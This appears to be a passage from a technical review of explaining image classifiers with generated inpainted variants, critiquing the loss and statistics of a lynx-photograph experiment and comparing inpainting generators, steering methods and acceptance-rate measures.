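Thakur and Fischmeister credit the technique partly to the inventors of the context encoder, but a context encoder gives one fill for one hole, so it couldn't turn 64 random codes into 64 variants. The variety comes entirely from the random starts, and neither loss rewards fills for differing from each other. All k searches have to fit the same surroundings, and several may end at nearly the same picture, so the description of the resulting set as "exhaustive" is hard to accept. The k fills are not even a random sample of all plausible fills, since the search may reach some much more easily than others.

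### What the printed loss compares

The larger problem is the mask in the context loss. By the stated definition, R at any pixel is the share of the surrounding window that lies outside the box, so 1 − R is the share that lies inside. For pixels outside the box, this is the weight that Yeh and colleagues use. For pixels inside, their weight is zero, while 1 − R is at its largest. With the 15 by 15 window that Thakur and Fischmeister used, and a box at least that wide, the weights near the middle of a straight edge are:

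| Position of the pixel | Weight by the rule of Yeh and colleagues | 1 − R as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels outside | 0 | 0 |
| 4 pixels outside | 4/15 | 4/15 |
| Outside, touching the edge | 7/15 | 7/15 |
| Inside, touching the edge | 0 | 8/15 |
| 4 pixels inside | 0 | 11/15 |
| 8 pixels inside or deeper | 0 | 1 |

With a box of 30 by 30 pixels, about 77% of the total weight would fall inside the box, so the search would compare the generated picture mainly with the content it is supposed to replace.

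If the program worked this way, the variants would be the generator's best copies of the original region. Every search would aim at the same face from a different starting code. A high acceptance rate would show that the generator can copy a lynx well enough for the classifier, but we would learn little about what else the classifier accepts. Any feature that recurred in the variants could just come from the original photograph.

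The most likely explanation is an error in the notation. Thakur and Fischmeister write the damaged image as (1 − R) ⊙ I, which makes sense only if R marks the box. If R is the unblurred box B, their context loss compares the same pixels as Yeh and colleagues' 2016 version. Multiplying the printed weight by 1 − B would also fix the blurred version, because it sets the weight to zero inside the box and leaves it unchanged outside. Thakur and Fischmeister's text also describes a reconstruction from neighbouring pixels, as does *Security and Interpretability in Automotive Systems* (Thakur, 2022), a summary of Thakur's doctoral thesis.

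However, the conference poster doesn't support the repaired version. There, Thakur and Fischmeister give the reconstruction loss as the mean squared error between the input and the generated picture, with no mask, so it would again include the original content of the box. It is unclear from the published descriptions which loss the program used, so we have to allow for partial copying in the results.

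### The lynx test

Thakur and Fischmeister chose the lynx photograph because the background is similar to the animal in colour and pattern, which makes the lynx hard to single out. ResNet50 classified the photograph as a lynx with a score of 62.15%.

Thakur and Fischmeister trained a GAN as the generator, using 40,000 ImageNet images that they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels to save time. If those images were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes that ResNet50 distinguishes, there were about 40 per class. Yeh and colleagues had about 200,000 photographs of faces alone. Thakur and Fischmeister then used 64 random codes to make 64 variants, enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels and ran ResNet50 on them.

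They attribute the variants' blocky look to this enlargement, so they seem to have enlarged whole variants, including the surroundings. If so, the surroundings also lost detail, and each variant differs from the original photograph everywhere. Comparing a variant's score with 62.15% would then mix the effect of the new content with that of the lower resolution. They could have separated the two effects by shrinking and enlarging the original photograph and classifying it again, but they report no such control.

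They write that the variants correctly classified as lynx had an average accuracy of 64%. This figure could be the acceptance rate, which is the share of all variants classified as lynx, or the mean lynx score of the variants that were kept. Suppose four variants have lynx scores of 0.70, 0.58, 0.20 and 0.10, and lynx ranks first only in the first two. The acceptance rate is then 50%, while the mean score of the kept variants is 64%.

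The figure is probably the mean score. The 62.15% for the original, which they also call accuracy, can only be a score because it belongs to a single photograph. Their histograms give an accuracy for each variant, and one of their graphs plots the number of correct classifications separately from their accuracy. If so, ResNet50 was on average about as confident in the kept variants as in the original. The mean doesn't show how many variants failed, and the selection raises it because variants with low lynx scores mostly drop out before the averaging.

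We also can't tell from a mean score of 64% whether the fills or the surroundings preserved the class. The box covered much of the face, but other parts of the animal were probably still visible around it. A plain grey box in the same place would have been a useful comparison.

The figure could also be an acceptance rate, since 41 of 64 variants is 64.1%. In that case, 23 variants lost the class, so the contents of the box clearly affected the classification. With so few variants, the rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 75%, which would apply only to further refills of this photograph by the same search and generator.

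In the abstract, Thakur and Fischmeister instead claim a classification accuracy of 89%. The abstract in the conference listing and the poster give the same number, but the text of the preprint never derives it. The 89% may be the acceptance rate, since 57 of 64 variants is 89.1%, and the 64% may be the mean score of the kept variants, which would make the two figures compatible.

The standard deviation of 0.2% that Thakur and Fischmeister add in the poster makes this harder to believe. If 89% is an acceptance rate from repeated batches of 64, chance alone would make it vary by about 4 percentage points, and a single variant changes it by 1.6. If 89% is a mean score, a standard deviation of 0.2% would mean that ResNet50 gave nearly the same score to every variant, which would be odd for 64 different faces. A mean score of 89% would also conflict with the 64% in the text, unless the two come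 from different sets of variants. Without an explanation, the 89% shouldn't be used as the method's success rate, and the poster reports it only for the lynx.

Thakur and Fischmeister say that other images from the ImageNet test set followed a similar trend, but they don't say how many they tried or give any figures for them.

### The dark patch

In most of the kept variants, Thakur and Fischmeister saw a blob that was black near the mouth and lower part of the nose. They concluded that this area is essential for the lynx class.

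This is the most interesting result in the test because a map alone couldn't have produced this guess about content. The guess may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. All 64 fills come from one generator and have to fit the same surroundings, so they would probably have a lot in common even without selection by ResNet50. If 60 of the 64 fills had a dark patch regardless of their class, we would expect about 94% of the kept variants to have one too. Thakur and Fischmeister describe only the kept variants, so we can't compare the 94% with the rate among the rejected ones.

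The patch could also come from the original photograph. If the search used the context loss as printed, or the unmasked loss on the poster, it favored images that reproduced the lynx's own nose and mouth. At 64 by 64 pixels, a generator with little training on lynxes might produce only a dark smudge there.

Even a patch that appeared only in kept variants might not be essential, since it could occur alongside another feature that ResNet50 relies on, such as the outline of the muzzle. A more direct test would be to lighten only the patch in each kept variant and run ResNet50 again. If ResNet50 no longer classified most of the variants as lynx, and lightening an equally large patch elsewhere on the face had little effect, the conclusion would be much better supported, at least for this photograph.

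### Histograms and t-scores

The kept variants are informative only if they differ from the original. To show that they do, Thakur and Fischmeister plot a histogram of the pixel values in each refilled region beside one for the original region, and report a t-score for the difference. They conclude that the fills differ significantly from the original and therefore count as alternative explanations.

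They don't print the formula, but the usual t-score for two groups is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the mean pixel value, s the standard deviation and n the number of pixels. With many pixels, even a tiny difference gives a large t. Suppose two regions of 100 by 100 pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels each, and their means differ by 2 levels out of 255. The t-score is 2.8, well above the usual threshold of about 2, although hardly anyone would see the difference.

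The formula also assumes that the pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and enlarging the image makes them more so. At the sizes used in the lynx test, an enlarged area of 100 by 100 pixels contains only about 816 pixels' worth of generated content. With 816 pixels in each region, the same difference of 2 levels gives a t-score of 0.8, which is not significant. If Thakur and Fischmeister calculated their t-scores on the enlarged variants, the resizing alone made the scores 3.5 times as large.

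The t-score can also miss large differences. A histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are, so a mirrored or upside-down lynx face has the same histogram as the original and a t-score of zero. Thakur and Fischmeister name rotation and inversion among the variations they hope to find, but the t-score barely detects either. It can show that a fill is darker or lighter on average than the original region. To detect changes in shape or position, a user would have to compare the regions pixel by pixel, or compare the features that a separate network extracts from them.

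### Shrinking the box

Thakur and Fischmeister also repeated the refilling with progressively smaller boxes, in steps of 10%, down to half the original size. The number of variants classified as lynx rose as the box shrank. They attribute this to the generator having more of the surrounding image to use, which helps it produce content that fits better.

That may be part of the reason, but the number should rise anyway as more of the original lynx stays in place. In the smallest version, three quarters of the original region is untouched if "half the original size" refers to the sides of the box, or half if it refers to the area. Repeating the series with a grey box of each size would show how much of the rise is due to the generator.

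They cite the fall in reconstruction loss as the box shrank as further evidence. If they added up the errors over all pixels, the loss would fall anyway, because a smaller box has a shorter rim to match. For a 30 by 30 box and a 15 by 15 window, halving the box's sides cuts the total weight outside the box by 53%, so the loss could drop by half with no improvement in fit. With the weights as printed, the total weight would fall by 75%. They would need to report the error per weighted pixel to show that the fills matched better.

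With 80% of the region in the box, they report an average accuracy of 63.4%, and they recommend choosing the box size carefully so that the fills suit the context. The 63.4% can't be a share of 64 variants, because 40 variants would give 62.5% and 41 would give 64.1%. It is probably another mean score, or else an average over several batches. If the earlier 64% comes from the full box, shrinking the box barely changed the figure. That also suggests a mean score, since the number of kept variants is supposed to have risen.

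The recommendation also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the method. Thakur and Fischmeister count a fill as better when it resembles the original region, but a smaller box with a closer match leaves less variation to learn from.

### Repeating the test

No one, including Thakur and Fischmeister, appears to have published a replication of the lynx test. The X-ray study tested the latent search but involved no classifier. Thakur describes the refilling again in the summary of her thesis but gives no new figures for it. Her main subject is a system that detects forged messages inside a vehicle from the power consumption of its electronic control units. She explains the system's false alarms with a saliency method for time series, which scores each stretch of a signal, but the summary reports no refilled signals.

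A replication would have to choose the length of the latent code, the number of search steps and the learning rate, which Thakur and Fischmeister don't give, and correct the context loss. Running 64 searches at 64 by 64 pixels takes little computing power by today's standards, and the same program could run the printed and corrected versions of the context loss on a few hundred photographs. If the dark patch and the high acceptance rate appeared only with the printed version, copying would be the likely cause of both.

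## Choosing a generator

Users of the method can now choose from much better generators than the small GAN in the lynx test. The generator's fills must fit their surroundings, or the classifier may react to the mismatch. They must also look like real photographs, because a score for an image unlike anything in the training data is weak evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary images. The fills must differ from one another too, since 64 copies of the same face amount to one variant.

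These requirements pull in different directions. A perfect copy of the original region fits the surroundings and looks real, but it adds nothing.

### How an inpainter fills a hole

A feed-forward inpainter is a network that takes an image and a mask and returns the completed image in one pass. It is trained on real photographs with holes cut in them, and rewarded for fills that resemble real content. LaMa, a widely used example with 27 million parameters, shrinks the image, passes it through 6 to 18 processing blocks and enlarges it again. The blocks use Fourier transforms, which describe an image as a sum of waves that span its whole width, so every part of the fill can depend on distant surroundings.

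Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, write the filling step as

x′ = 𝓘(x, M)

where x is the original image, M the mask and 𝓘 the inpainter. The formula contains no latent code and no noise, so the same photograph with the same box always gives the same fill. That is enough for removing an object, but not for generating 64 variants.

A diffusion inpainter gets its variety from random noise. Its developers add noise to real images and train a network to estimate that noise. *MaskDiME* gives the usual formula for the noisy image at step t:

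z(t) = √ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ(t) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. If ᾱ(t) is 0.64, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a noise draw of −1 becomes 0.8 · 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. To fill a hole, the program runs this process backwards:

1. Start from a picture of pure noise.
2. Let the network estimate the noise, and remove a little of it.
3. Outside the hole, replace the result with the original photograph plus the amount of noise that belongs to this step.
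4. Repeat until no noise is left.

The third step keeps the surroundings fixed so that the network can match the fill to them. Different starting noise produces a different fill, and many versions of the procedure also add fresh noise at every step. Unlike the latent search, the procedure needs no separate optimisation for each variant.

*DiverseFlow* (Morshed and Boddeti, 2025) uses flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. A flow model predicts the direction in which to change the picture at each step, and in this version all the randomness comes from the starting noise. At each step, the inpainting algorithm also estimates the finished picture, compares it with the visible pixels and corrects the direction. It uses 200 steps for a face because this correction converges more slowly than ordinary generation from text.

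Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model that takes a text prompt, works on a compressed version of the image. Decompressing the image doesn't restore every pixel exactly, so the surroundings can change. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, retrained the decompressing part for each photograph to reduce these changes. Pasting the original pixels back outside the box is simpler but may leave a visible seam. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* warns that Nano Banana 2, another diffusion-based generator, may also change content outside the mask. With any generator, it is worth checking that the surroundings are unchanged before running the classifier.

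### Inpainting instead of grey patches

The first systematic evidence that inpainting improves explanations dates from 2020. Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put the feed-forward inpainter DeepFill into three methods that produce saliency maps. DeepFill is the network that FIDO uses under the name Contextual Attention. The three methods were:

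- Sliding Patch, which moves a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels across the image and records how far the class probability falls
- LIME, which greys out random sets of irregular pieces
- Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for the smallest area whose blurring removes the class

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey or blurred content in each method with DeepFill's output. They made no other changes, except that they first had to simplify Meaningful Perturbation. They tested two ResNet50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a collection of scenes. For each classifier they used 2,000 correctly classified images and a DeepFill model trained on the same collection. The saliency score, taken from FIDO's largest test, rewards small crops with a high class score. The results on ImageNet were as follows, with lower values better throughout.

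| Method | Filling | Localisation error | Deletion score | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding Patch | grey | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.3774 |
| Sliding Patch | inpainted | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.3122 |
| LIME | grey | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1191 |
| LIME | inpainted | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1159 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | blurred | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.0890 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | inpainted | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.0540 |

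Inpainting improved every score, as well as the deletion and saliency scores on Places365. Some of the gains are small, however. The simplification accounts for nearly all of the drop in localisation error from the original Meaningful Perturbation's 29.35% to 24.03%. Agarwal and Nguyen also say that the inpainted version of this method beat all others on deletion, but LIME with inpainting scored better on both collections.

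A strong argument for inpainting comes from how the classifier responded to grey images. Given 100,000 partly greyed images that LIME's method produced from 200 photographs, it assigned about 20.5% to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). When the pieces were inpainted instead, its predictions were spread almost evenly across classes. The classifier had evidently reacted to the grey pieces themselves, which a user of generated variants wants to avoid.

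In another test, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in different ways. A separate classifier, Inception-v3, correctly classified 92.3% of the intact photographs, 26.4% of those with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one and 8.9% with an inpainted hole. Blurred birds were therefore about three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. Agarwal and Nguyen write that this is also true of greyed birds, but their figures don't support that. Random noise removed even more of the evidence, leaving 4.4% of the photographs correctly classified, although it looks nothing like a photograph.

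Removing an object is a different task from finding alternatives to it. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car with a grey patch, the class probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When they inpainted the patch with DeepFill instead, the probability was 0.840 because DeepFill completed the car. This is a mixed result for a saliency map, since the patch then hides nothing. The completed car would be a useful variant if it differed from the original, but DeepFill produces only one version.

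DeepFill's results also depend on which parts of the image remain visible. On 50 bird photographs, it filled bird-shaped holes convincingly, but when only the bird was visible, it produced backgrounds with stray feathers and beaks. A large box could cause the same problem if it leaves little more than part of an object visible.

### Realism in newer models

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa in the inpainted version of LIME. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a classification network extracts from two sets of images. A low FID means the features have similar averages and spreads in both sets. They compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,000 altered copies and obtained an FID of 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for pieces filled with their own average colour, and 56.5 for DeepFill.

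DeepFill surprisingly did worse than flat colour, although Agarwal and Nguyen found that its fills looked much more natural. Lindl and colleagues used a reimplementation of DeepFill, which may explain part of the gap. The FID is also an incomplete measure here, because an inpainter can score well by restoring the original object.

LaMa sometimes redraws the object that was masked out. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips but left a thin rim of them visible, and LaMa redrew the rose hips from the rim. When they widened the mask by a few pixels, the rose hips no longer appeared. Such near-copies would inflate the acceptance rate, which is another reason to widen a tight outline before filling it.

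Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainters on their drone photographs of seals: LaMa and three text-prompted models, Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills. SDXL's fills were sometimes photorealistic but varied in quality. They chose Stable Diffusion, which they found the most reliable, but they judged by eye and report no scores. The ranking may not carry over to other photographs, since aerial views of ice are very different from most of these models' training images, but it shows that a newer or larger model isn't necessarily better.

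Their results also show why one fill per photograph is not enough. They fixed the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so that others could reproduce the experiment. However, in one case the detector found nothing in one fill but found a seal, with a confidence of 0.45, in another that looked alike to a person. The detection threshold was 0.40, so a small difference in the pixels was enough to change the result.

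The reported mean confidence for the eight images in which removal failed is 0.108, down from 0.696. Detections below 0.40 didn't count, so 0.108 can't be the mean of those eight. It is probably the mean over all 44 images, with zeros for the 36 successful removals. The mean for the eight failures would then be about 0.59, not much lower than before. That would mean the detector either stopped detecting the seal or detected it with nearly the same confidence, which an average over all images hides.

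Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also reversed the variant method, keeping the seals and generating new backgrounds. They placed the seals from each of the 44 images in 15 settings, including a desert, a city and an office, and the detector missed them in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). It missed them most often on beaches (31.8%). In some settings the detector also labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals, so a surviving detection doesn't always mean that the detector found the original animal. Still, the test usefully complements generated variants. If the class survives in most new surroundings but disappears with most new content in the region, the classifier probably relied on that region.

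### Getting fills that differ

Fills generated from independent starting noise differ, but not necessarily by much. Morshed and Boddeti illustrate this with an artificial dataset with ten clusters, six common and four rare. Ten independent samples from one flow model covered only 5.64 clusters on average. In 1,000 trials with each of four types of flow model, ten independent samples never covered all ten.

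DiverseFlow generates several pictures at once and pushes them apart while they form. At each step, it estimates what the finished pictures will look like and uses a separate network to extract their features. It then builds a matrix L of the similarities between the pictures, where 1 means identical, and scores the whole set by

det(L) / det(L + I)

where I is the identity matrix. For two pictures with similarity s, this comes to (1 − s²) / (4 − s²). The score is 0.06 if s is 0.9 and 0.24 if s is 0.2, and it is zero for two identical pictures. DiverseFlow computes how each picture would have to change to raise the score, and adds a small push in that direction. (Some of the printed formulas subtract the push, which would draw the pictures together, while the last algorithm in the paper correctly adds it.) With this push, ten samples reached 7.11 of the ten clusters on average.

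Morshed and Boddeti also filled holes in 500 face photographs, four times each. DiverseFlow made the fills clearly more varied when the hole covered a large part of the face, but had little effect on small holes, where the visible skin leaves few possibilities. A sampling technique therefore cannot make the fills much more varied if the box is too small.

With large models, memory limits the technique to about four pictures at a time, although later batches can be made to differ from earlier ones. It sometimes blends two ideas into one picture, such as a coin embossed with a deer's head for the prompt "a buck". It also can't produce anything the generator hasn't learned.

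Another drawback for the variant method is that DiverseFlow's fills are not independent. DiverseFlow overrepresents rare content by design, so the share of its fills that keep the class doesn't estimate the share among the generator's ordinary fills. It seems best to estimate the acceptance rate from independent fills, then use DiverseFlow to look for kinds of content that those fills missed.

### Three ways to steer a fill

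Without steering, the surroundings and the training data determine the fill. This is the cleanest setting for explaining a classifier, because the classifier is not used until the fills are finished. However, the fills are biased towards whatever was common in the training data. A generator trained on many images of forks beside plates of broccoli will draw forks, and rare objects that the classifier would also label as broccoli may never appear. Repeating the analysis with a different kind of generator, as suggested earlier for FIDO, can help expose this bias.

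The user can instead name the content in a prompt. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, do this with Stable Diffusion in order to test saliency maps. Their method, stratified inpainting, goes as follows:

1. Find the class with the second-highest score for the photograph.
2. Mask the 10% of the image that the saliency map ranks highest, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
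3. Fill the masked patches with the name of the second-ranked class as the prompt.
4. Check whether the classifier now predicts that class.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the image, up to 50%.

The second-ranked class is usually the easiest believable alternative, because it tends to share features with the first. Naming it in advance also makes the test stricter. If a classifier changes its prediction from a dog to a jigsaw puzzle because the image is damaged, that counts as a success for the saliency map under the older tests but not under stratified inpainting. Cohen and colleagues inpaint at most half the image because, with more space, Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object of the named class. The classifier may then switch to that class regardless of where the original evidence was.

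They also check whether the new content caused the switch. After a successful fill, they compute a new saliency map for the second class and find the share of its most important pixels that lie either in the filled patches or where the original map already supported that class. They weight the success by this share, so a success with a share of 80% counts as 0.8.

The benefit of inpainting depends on the classifier. On ResNet50, stratified inpainting separated real saliency maps from random ones better than blurring did (0.49 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1) and much better than deleting pixels (0.26). On ViT, a transformer network, blurring did slightly better than inpainting (0.59 against 0.57).

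The drawback of a prompt is that the variants then depend on how the generator depicts the class. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for each ImageNet class name and kept a class only if the classifier recognised at least half of them. For ResNet50, only 661 of the 1,000 classes passed. Morshed and Boddeti report that Stable Diffusion never drew a computer mouse for the prompt "a mouse". Another of their generators drew four scarlet macaws when prompted for macaws, although macaws can also be blue and yellow. If a user filled a box with such macaws and found red in every kept variant, the red would come from the generator, not the classifier.

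Naming the original class also makes the test partly circular. Fills of broccoli in a photograph of broccoli will mostly keep the class, so a high acceptance rate is expected. Naming a different class is more informative when the model still predicts the original class, as happened with half of the convincing boats in the seal study. But the user has to check that the named object is there. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues report that 26 of 44 attempted boat replacements eliminated the detections, and their other counts imply that 16 of those 26 contained no convincing boat. Those 16 are effectively removals, so they aren't evidence of how the model responds to boats.

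A prompt can describe a specific scenario instead of just naming a class. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) first collects several scenarios for what a masked region might contain, then has a language model turn each one into a concrete caption for a FLUX inpainter. The instructions allow only the visible part of the image as evidence. This could give more varied fills than random noise alone, but their range would depend on the scenarios collected.

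The most direct form of steering uses the classifier's gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that would raise a chosen score fastest. MaskDiME adds noise to the photograph, then removes it step by step, shifting the picture slightly at each step towards a higher score for the target class. Two further terms penalise differences from the original. At every step, MaskDiME selects the pixels with the largest gradients, usually the top 10%, and allows only those to change. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as cougar and cheetah, it reached the target class for at least 99.7% of images.

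In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) fix the region in advance and change only its content. They argue that edits scattered over the whole image make it hard to tell what changed the class and easy for people to see what they expected. Their method uses the classifier to guide inpainting of the region, which a user can draw by hand, for example around a single feature. In *MaskDiME*'s comparison, the method reached the target class for 94.7% of images when turning horses into zebras, and for all images in the other two class pairs. Its images were also more realistic than MaskDiME's, with an FID of 8.0 against 32.5 for the zebras.

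A high success rate is limited evidence that the variants are good, because the classifier that judges them also guided their generation. Tiny changes across an image can alter a classifier's prediction while being almost invisible to a person, and following the gradient is a very effective way to find them. In one of MaskDiME's own tests, with strong guidance and no masks, the classifier assigned every face to the target class, but the images had visible flaws and an FID of 15.94, compared with 0.71 for the full method.

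Some researchers add a second classifier, trained to resist tiny changes to the image, so that the gradient produces visible edits. Luu and colleagues object that the edits may then reflect the second classifier instead of the one under study. They use only the target classifier's gradient, set it to zero outside the region, and combine it with a text prompt for the desired class. This avoids the second classifier, but both the prompt and the gradient can bias the result.

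Gradient steering also reduces variety. Over five runs with different noise, the average perceptual distance between faces was 0.0395 for MaskDiME and 0.2139 for DiME, an older method that edits the whole image. *MaskDiME* points out that part of the gap comes from DiME's needless changes to the background. For generating variants, a fairer comparison would measure the distance only inside the edited region.

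These methods use the gradient to steer fills toward a different class. If fills were steered toward the original class instead, most would keep it for that reason, and the acceptance rate would measure the strength of the steering. The gradient is more useful for testing whether any realistic content in the region could change the class. Unsteered fills from a diffusion or flow model are the best starting point for the variants, and prompts can then add content that the generator rarely produces without them.

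| Generator | Steering | Access needed to the classifier | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward inpainter, such as LaMa | None | Predicted class | Only one fill per hole, sometimes a near-copy of the original |
| Diffusion or flow model with independent noise | None | Predicted class | Common content crowds out rare content |
| Flow model with DiverseFlow | Fills pushed apart | Predicted class | Acceptance rate no longer reflects ordinary fills |
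| Text-prompted diffusion model | Class name or description | Predicted class, or the two highest-ranked classes | Fills reflect the generator's idea of the class |
| Masked diffusion, such as MaskDiME | Classifier's gradient | Gradients through the network | Fills exploit the classifier's weaknesses and vary little |

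## Deciding which variants count

Once the fills are finished, the user has to decide which variants to keep. Thakur and Fischmeister keep a variant if the "model prediction remains unaltered", but they don't say what counts as altered. The test could be whether the original class still ranks first, whether its score reaches a certain threshold, or whether its score stays close to the original, and the choice can change which variants are kept.

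### What "unaltered" can mean

Suppose the broccoli photograph originally had a broccoli score of 0.62, and we generate six variants:

| Variant | Broccoli score | Best other class | Broccoli ranks first | Score at least 0.40 | Score within 0.10 of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.07 | kept | kept | rejected |
| B | 0.58 | 0.20 | kept | kept | kept |
| C | 0.47 | 0.31 | kept | kept | rejected |
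| D | 0.41 | 0.44 | rejected | kept | rejected |
| E | 0.28 | 0.19 | kept | rejected | rejected |
| F | 0.12 | 0.63 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Ranking and the 0.40 threshold each keep four variants, but they differ on D and E. The margin keeps only B. It rejects A because the classifier is more confident about A than about the original, so it makes more sense for the margin to limit only how far the score may fall.

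The natural default is to count a variant if the classifier still ranks the original class first, because this requires only the predicted class. But with 1,000 classes, a class can rank first with a very low score. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* shows a photograph that ResNet50 classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A small set of its pixels still ranked "washbasin" first, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set reached 0.757, higher than the whole photograph. The paper adds a minimum confidence to its definitions, which would exclude cases like the small set.

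A fixed threshold suits detectors, which report only objects above a chosen confidence. In the seal study, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of images with no detection at a confidence of 0.40 or above after the edit. If a seal's confidence falls from 0.42 to 0.39, the seal counts as lost and adds the full 0.42, not 0.03, to their average drop in confidence.

A class's probability also depends on the other classes. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) point out that it can fall because there is less evidence for the class or because another class has become more likely. For one photograph of an elephant, the three highest-ranked classes were all kinds of elephant, and the classifier used the ears to tell them apart. A refill that changes the ears slightly could therefore change the top class while still showing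 an obvious elephant. To find out what makes the classifier recognize an elephant of any kind, it is better to treat the three classes as one.

It is best to choose the rule before looking at the variants, and to report how many pass under at least one other rule. If the number changes a lot from one rule to another, many variants are close to the boundary.

### The acceptance rate

The acceptance rate estimates the chance that the class survives a refill, given the surroundings. If s stands for the surroundings and r for a fill, that chance is

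A = Σ q(r | s) · K(r, s)

where the sum runs over all possible fills, q(r | s) is the probability that the generator produces r in these surroundings, and K is 1 if the user keeps the variant and 0 otherwise. Nobody can go through all possible fills, so the user draws n of them independently and divides the number kept by n.

Suppose 48 of 64 variants keep the class, which gives an acceptance rate of 75%. Another 64 fills would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty:

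( a + z²/2n ± z · √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here a is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 48 of 64 variants, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. With four times as many variants, 192 of 256, the rate is still 75%, but the interval is about half as wide, from 69% to 80%.

The formula assumes that the fills are independent. If the 64 fills were 16 different pictures with four near-copies of each, the interval should be based on 12 of 16 and would run from roughly 50% to 90%.

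The interval also doesn't measure whether q is a reasonable distribution, and drawing more samples won't correct a poor one. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) notes that a generator may favour content that looks plausible in general but has little support in the particular photograph.

### Averaging the scores instead

Counting variants discards the size of each score. Prediction difference analysis, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, averages the scores instead. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had introduced the idea in 2008 for single features, and Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to patches of an image. For a patch w in an image x, they estimate the class probability without knowledge of the patch:

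p(c | x without w) = Σ p(w | x without w) · p(c | x with w)

The sum runs over the possible contents of w. This is the formula for the acceptance rate with the class score in place of the yes or no. They then compare the result with the original score by the weight of evidence:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where odds = p / (1 − p)

If the original score is 0.8, the odds are 4 and their base-2 logarithm is 2. If the average score over the refills is 0.5, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the patch contributed a weight of evidence of 2. A negative weight means the patch was evidence against the class, so refilling it would raise the score. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the class while parts of its body counted against it, probably because the classifier treated them as evidence for a white wolf, the class it scored second highest.

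Zintgraf and colleagues slid a 10-by-10-pixel patch across the image and refilled it ten times at each position. They drew the fills from a multivariate normal distribution conditioned on the two-pixel border around the patch. They gave each pixel the average weight of the patches that contained it. One image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. They saw no significant difference with more than ten samples, but ten would be too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If 7 of 10 variants keep the class, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

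Two sets of variants can also have the same average score but different acceptance rates. Four variants that each score 0.55 all keep the class, and their average is 0.55. Two variants at 0.99 and two at 0.11 have the same average, but only half of them keep the class. In the second case the content of the region clearly matters, which the average alone doesn't show. Reporting both figures, each clearly labeled, also avoids the confusion over the 64% in the lynx test.

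Both measures make a region look unimportant when the generator redraws the original object, as LaMa did with the rose hips. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a patch gets a high weight only if it matters to the class and is also hard to predict from its neighbours. They welcome this because it gives less weight to redundant pixels, but it is a drawback for generated variants.

### Whether the region or the surroundings kept the class

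A variant may be kept because its new content still shows features of the class, as a differently shaped floret would, or because the surroundings alone are enough for the classifier to predict the class. An acceptance rate of 75% is consistent with either explanation.

To separate them, the user can refill the same box with plausible content that lacks the object, such as bare plate, and run the classifier again. Suppose 48 of 64 ordinary refills (75%) and 44 of 64 object-free refills (69%) stay in the broccoli class. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +22 percentage points, so there is no good evidence that the region's content matters. If only 6 of 64 object-free refills kept the class, the difference would be 66 points, with an interval of about 53 to 78, and the classification would depend mostly on the region.

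The comparison can understate the region's role because some of the ordinary refills may also lack the object. Suppose only half of them contain broccoli, and the other half keep the class 69% of the time, as the object-free refills do. For the overall rate to be 75%, the refills with broccoli must keep the class about 81% of the time. The difference would then be 12 points, twice the 6-point gap between the two overall rates. Sorting the ordinary refills by whether a person sees the object in them is therefore worthwhile.

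The choice of object-free content matters too. A grey box is quick to make, but the classifier may react to the grey. Stratified inpainting, the method of Cohen and colleagues, fills the box with realistic content of the second-ranked class, but that content can push its own class into first place. For example, the surroundings may be enough for "broccoli" to rank first when the box contains an empty plate, but not when it contains a convincing cauliflower. Ordinary background is safer, preferably of several kinds.

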